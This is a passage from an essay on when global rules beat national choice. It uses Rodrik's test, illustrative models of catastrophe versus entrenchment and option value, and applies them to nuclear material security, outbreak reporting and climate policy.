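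Rodrik thinks most disputed economic policies belong in neither group. Many are "beggar-thyself" policies, whose costs fall mainly on the country that adopts them, such as farm subsidies that raise food prices for its own consumers. He would leave these to national governments because outsiders can't reliably tell a mistake from a policy with a good local justification, and because democracies should be free to make their own mistakes. His third reason is that special interests can capture global rule-making, as he believes drug companies did when they obtained stricter patent rules through trade agreements. He notes that the drug industry leads American lobbying on trade by a wide margin, which shows how much the companies wanted to influence the rules but not how far they succeeded.

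For these policies he prefers rules about procedure. A government might have to publish its evidence and hear from the people affected, but it could then decide as it liked. He expects only modest benefits from such rules. He also doubts that negotiators can find the best balance between common standards and national variety, because "it is difficult to know where that optimal point may lie".

In a 2016 Project Syndicate column, Rodrik named climate change and pandemics as truly global problems, so his test is no argument against coordinating on them. The test is harder to apply to dangers that a country imposes on itself as well as on others. Lax laboratory safety can look like a beggar-thyself policy, because the country where an accident happens usually suffers first. But suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and prevents an expected $20 billion of damage worldwide. If the damage is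 spread evenly, a country with 4 per cent of the world's people would avoid only $0.8 billion of it, and would save money by refusing the measure. Applying the test to catastrophic risks therefore depends on how much of the damage a country would bear itself, even when it would suffer first.

Rodrik's test can also show that a global rule is justified without showing how strong the rule should be or how long it should last.

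### Weighing catastrophe against entrenchment

An illustration with invented figures shows how the balance might work when both kinds of loss are permanent. Let *c* be the amount of coordination, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible, and let a catastrophe count as a loss of 1. The expected loss is

0.20(1 − *c*)² + λ × 0.10*c*².

The first part is the loss expected from catastrophe, which falls from 0.20 to zero as coordination increases. The second is the loss expected from entrenchment, where λ is how bad entrenchment would be relative to catastrophe. Because of the squares, the first steps of coordination remove a lot of risk at little cost, while the last steps remove little and cost the most. The total is lowest where a little more coordination would add as much loss as it removes, which is where 0.40(1 − *c*) = 0.20λ*c*. This gives

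best *c* = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10λ).

| λ | Best level of coordination | Loss at the best level | Loss with no coordination | Loss with full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Coordination turns harmful once it passes the best level, because any further increase leaves people worse off. When λ is 1, full coordination is still twice as good as none. Showing that a world authority would be better than anarchy therefore doesn't show that it would be better than a weaker authority.

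Bryan Caplan wondered whether endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would imply a λ above 1. A rough guess is good enough when the losses change this smoothly. If λ is 1 and states choose 0.50 instead of 0.67, the expected loss rises only from 0.067 to 0.075.

The answer is very different if safety requires everyone to take part. The loss from catastrophe then stays at 0.20 for any *c* below 1 and drops to zero at 1. Partial coordination adds a danger of entrenchment without reducing the danger of catastrophe, so the only sensible choices are full coordination and none. With λ at 1, for example, stopping at 0.67 would give a total loss of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for full coordination and 0.20 for none. The loss from full coordination is 0.10λ, so it is better than none if λ is below 2 and worse if λ is above 2. Two people who disagree slightly about λ could therefore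 reasonably want opposite things if their estimates fall on either side of 2.

The figure for entrenchment also depends on how long the authority lasts. If a group has a 0.1 per cent chance of permanently capturing it each year, the chance over a century is about 10 per cent, but over a thousand years it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Replacing 0.10 with 0.63 in the formula, with λ at 1, lowers the best level of coordination from 0.67 to 0.24. But the risk of catastrophe also accumulates. If it is 20 per cent a century without coordination, it reaches 89 per cent over a thousand years. Using both long-run figures gives a best level of 0.59. An argument that counts one danger over a thousand years and the other over a hundred will be badly biased.

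The main weakness of the illustration is that *c* represents coordination as a single quantity. States can increase an agreement's scope, membership, enforcement, duration or centralisation separately, and increasing some of these improves safety much more than it raises the danger of entrenchment. Asking which of them to increase is often more useful than asking how much coordination to have overall.

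### When is it worth waiting?

People can sometimes avoid a permanent mistake by waiting until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry did so the same year. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but once it has flooded the valley it can't restore what was there. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat if it might do irreversible harm.

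Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD, discussing cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain and will learn something while they wait.

Suppose that states are considering a permanent agreement. Its value after the first ten years is equally likely to be 100 or −80, and they will know which once those ten years have passed. If they commit now, they can expect (100 − 80)/2, or 10, plus whatever benefit *B* the agreement brings in the first ten years. If they wait ten years, they will sign only if the value is 100, so they can expect half of 100, or 50. Learning the value before signing is therefore worth 50 − 10, or 40, and they should wait if *B* is less than 40.

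This is the case for caution about permanent institutions, but delaying one can also mean accepting a risk of permanent harm. If the agreement would remove a 3 per cent chance of a disaster costing 1,000 in those ten years, *B* is 30 and states should wait, but if it would remove a 5 per cent chance, *B* is 50 and they should sign. Catastrophe and entrenchment are both irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour signing or waiting. The OECD similarly notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the benefits it protects.

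A temporary agreement can be better than either committing now or waiting. It brings the early benefit *B* and still lets states decide later, so it is worth *B* + 50. However, this value depends heavily on whether the end date would hold. If there is a 25 per cent chance that states can't end the agreement, its value falls by a quarter of 40, to *B* + 40. It is still better than committing now, whatever the value of *B*, and better than waiting if *B* is above 10.

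States learn little about rare disasters by waiting if none occur, and if they would know no more after ten years, waiting has no quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the standard conclusions change when people can choose how far to go instead of only whether to act. States usually can, so the rule "never do anything irreversible until you know more" is too simple for them.

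### Five practical questions

Nobody can measure λ or the chance that an agreement will become permanent. Governments can still ask five questions about a proposed rule. These questions follow from the models and the history of earlier agreements.

- Would the harm that it prevents cross borders, so that countries acting alone would do too little about it?
- Could states reverse the rule if it proved to be a mistake?
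- Would anyone notice that it was a mistake?
- Would some country or group still be doing things differently, so that people could compare the results?
- Could one government, industry or faction take control of the rule and use it for its own purposes?

If the answer to the first question is no, there is little reason for a global rule. The other four questions concern the danger of having one. They depend on each other, since a right to repeal a rule is of little use if nobody can tell that the rule has failed. The questions are easier to answer for particular tasks than for whole subjects.

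| Question | Securing nuclear material | Reporting outbreaks | Cutting greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm cross borders? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can states reverse the rule? | Yes, but they can't undo a theft | Yes | Yes, but much of the warming would remain |
| Would anyone notice an error? | Perhaps only after a theft | Often within weeks | Slowly |
| Does a comparison survive? | For methods of protection | If independent scientists can publish | Yes |
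| Can one group capture it? | Nuclear states have an advantage | Hard if many sources report | Industries can win exemptions |

The case for a rule that covers every country is strongest for nuclear material. A thief needs only one poorly guarded store and can carry the material anywhere. The rule can also be narrow, since a country can guard and count its plutonium without changing how it governs anything else. The hardest part is detecting a failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled 8 tonnes a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need cameras, seals and the right to visit.

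Pathogen surveillance covers two different activities. The first, reporting outbreaks, does well on all five questions. Governments can change a list of reportable diseases, and a hidden outbreak tends to show up when travellers fall ill elsewhere. The main difficulty is getting governments to report honestly. After South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they would be punished for openness too, so compensating countries that report early might do more good than stricter enforcement.

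Monitoring individuals in case one of them makes a pathogen is much riskier than reporting outbreaks, because a government could use the same system against its opponents, who would then be less able to complain. Global agreement on reporting outbreaks is therefore no reason to accept global monitoring of people, even though officials might call both surveillance.

Climate policy needs broad participation but not uniform methods. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so countries can agree on cuts, use different methods such as taxes, regulations or subsidies, and compare the costs. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, which leaves plenty of room for experiment and gives a central authority little power to abuse. But it also lets countries promise too little, so the greater danger in climate policy is too little coordination.

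Cooling the planet with sulfate particles would be much harder to reverse than a carbon tax. If emissions continued and someone then stopped releasing the particles, the temperature would rise quickly towards what it would have been without them. Countries might have to keep the programme going for generations, along with whatever authority ran it. They should be much more careful about who could capture that authority than about who administers an emissions target.

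### When the answers conflict

The sharpest conflict concerns the right to leave. A rule that members can leave is easier to escape if it goes wrong, but a weakest-link problem requires everyone to stay. Suppose that 190 countries belong to an agreement and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves is

1 − 0.995^190 ≈ 61%.

An agreement that members can leave is unlikely to protect anyone for long if a single member's absence is enough to cause disaster. Forbidding exit solves that problem, but it removes one of the main protections against a bad rule and requires someone strong enough to enforce the ban.

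States can reduce the conflict by making the part that nobody may leave as small as possible. In the all-or-nothing version of the illustration, full coordination was better only if λ was below 2. If a narrower mandate cut the entrenchment figure from 0.10 to 0.02, full coordination would be better for any λ below 10. For nuclear material, the part that nobody may leave could be a duty to guard and account for what a country has, which would still apply if the country left the organization. Suppliers of nuclear fuel can already require that inspections of the fuel continue even if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

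Comparing methods of guarding plutonium by putting them into use is dangerous, because safety depends on the weakest method and a single failure could destroy a city. Governments can compare methods more safely through mock thefts, sending teams to try to break into their own stores and sharing what they learn. Publishing the full results would help thieves, but keeping them secret would let officials hide poor security. Inspectors from rival states could instead check one another's results confidentially, since each would have a reason to point out the others' failures.

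Requiring several independent keyholders to approve an emergency measure protects against capture but slows the response. States could let one official impose a measure immediately for two weeks, then require a large majority to extend it. The official could still do damage in two weeks, so this works only for measures that states can undo afterwards, such as travel restrictions, and not for releasing a self-spreading vaccine.

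When a conflict remains, states can ask which mistake they could correct. If a needless rule would cost money but they could repeal it, while the lack of a rule could let a pandemic kill millions, they should adopt the rule. If the danger is slow and visible but the proposed authority would be hard to remove, they should begin with something weaker. Neither answer works for Bostrom's pathogen that anyone could make at home, because the disaster and the authority needed to prevent it could both be permanent. The choice would depend on how likely people thought such a pathogen was, and on whether they would rather risk extinction or a tyranny that might never end.
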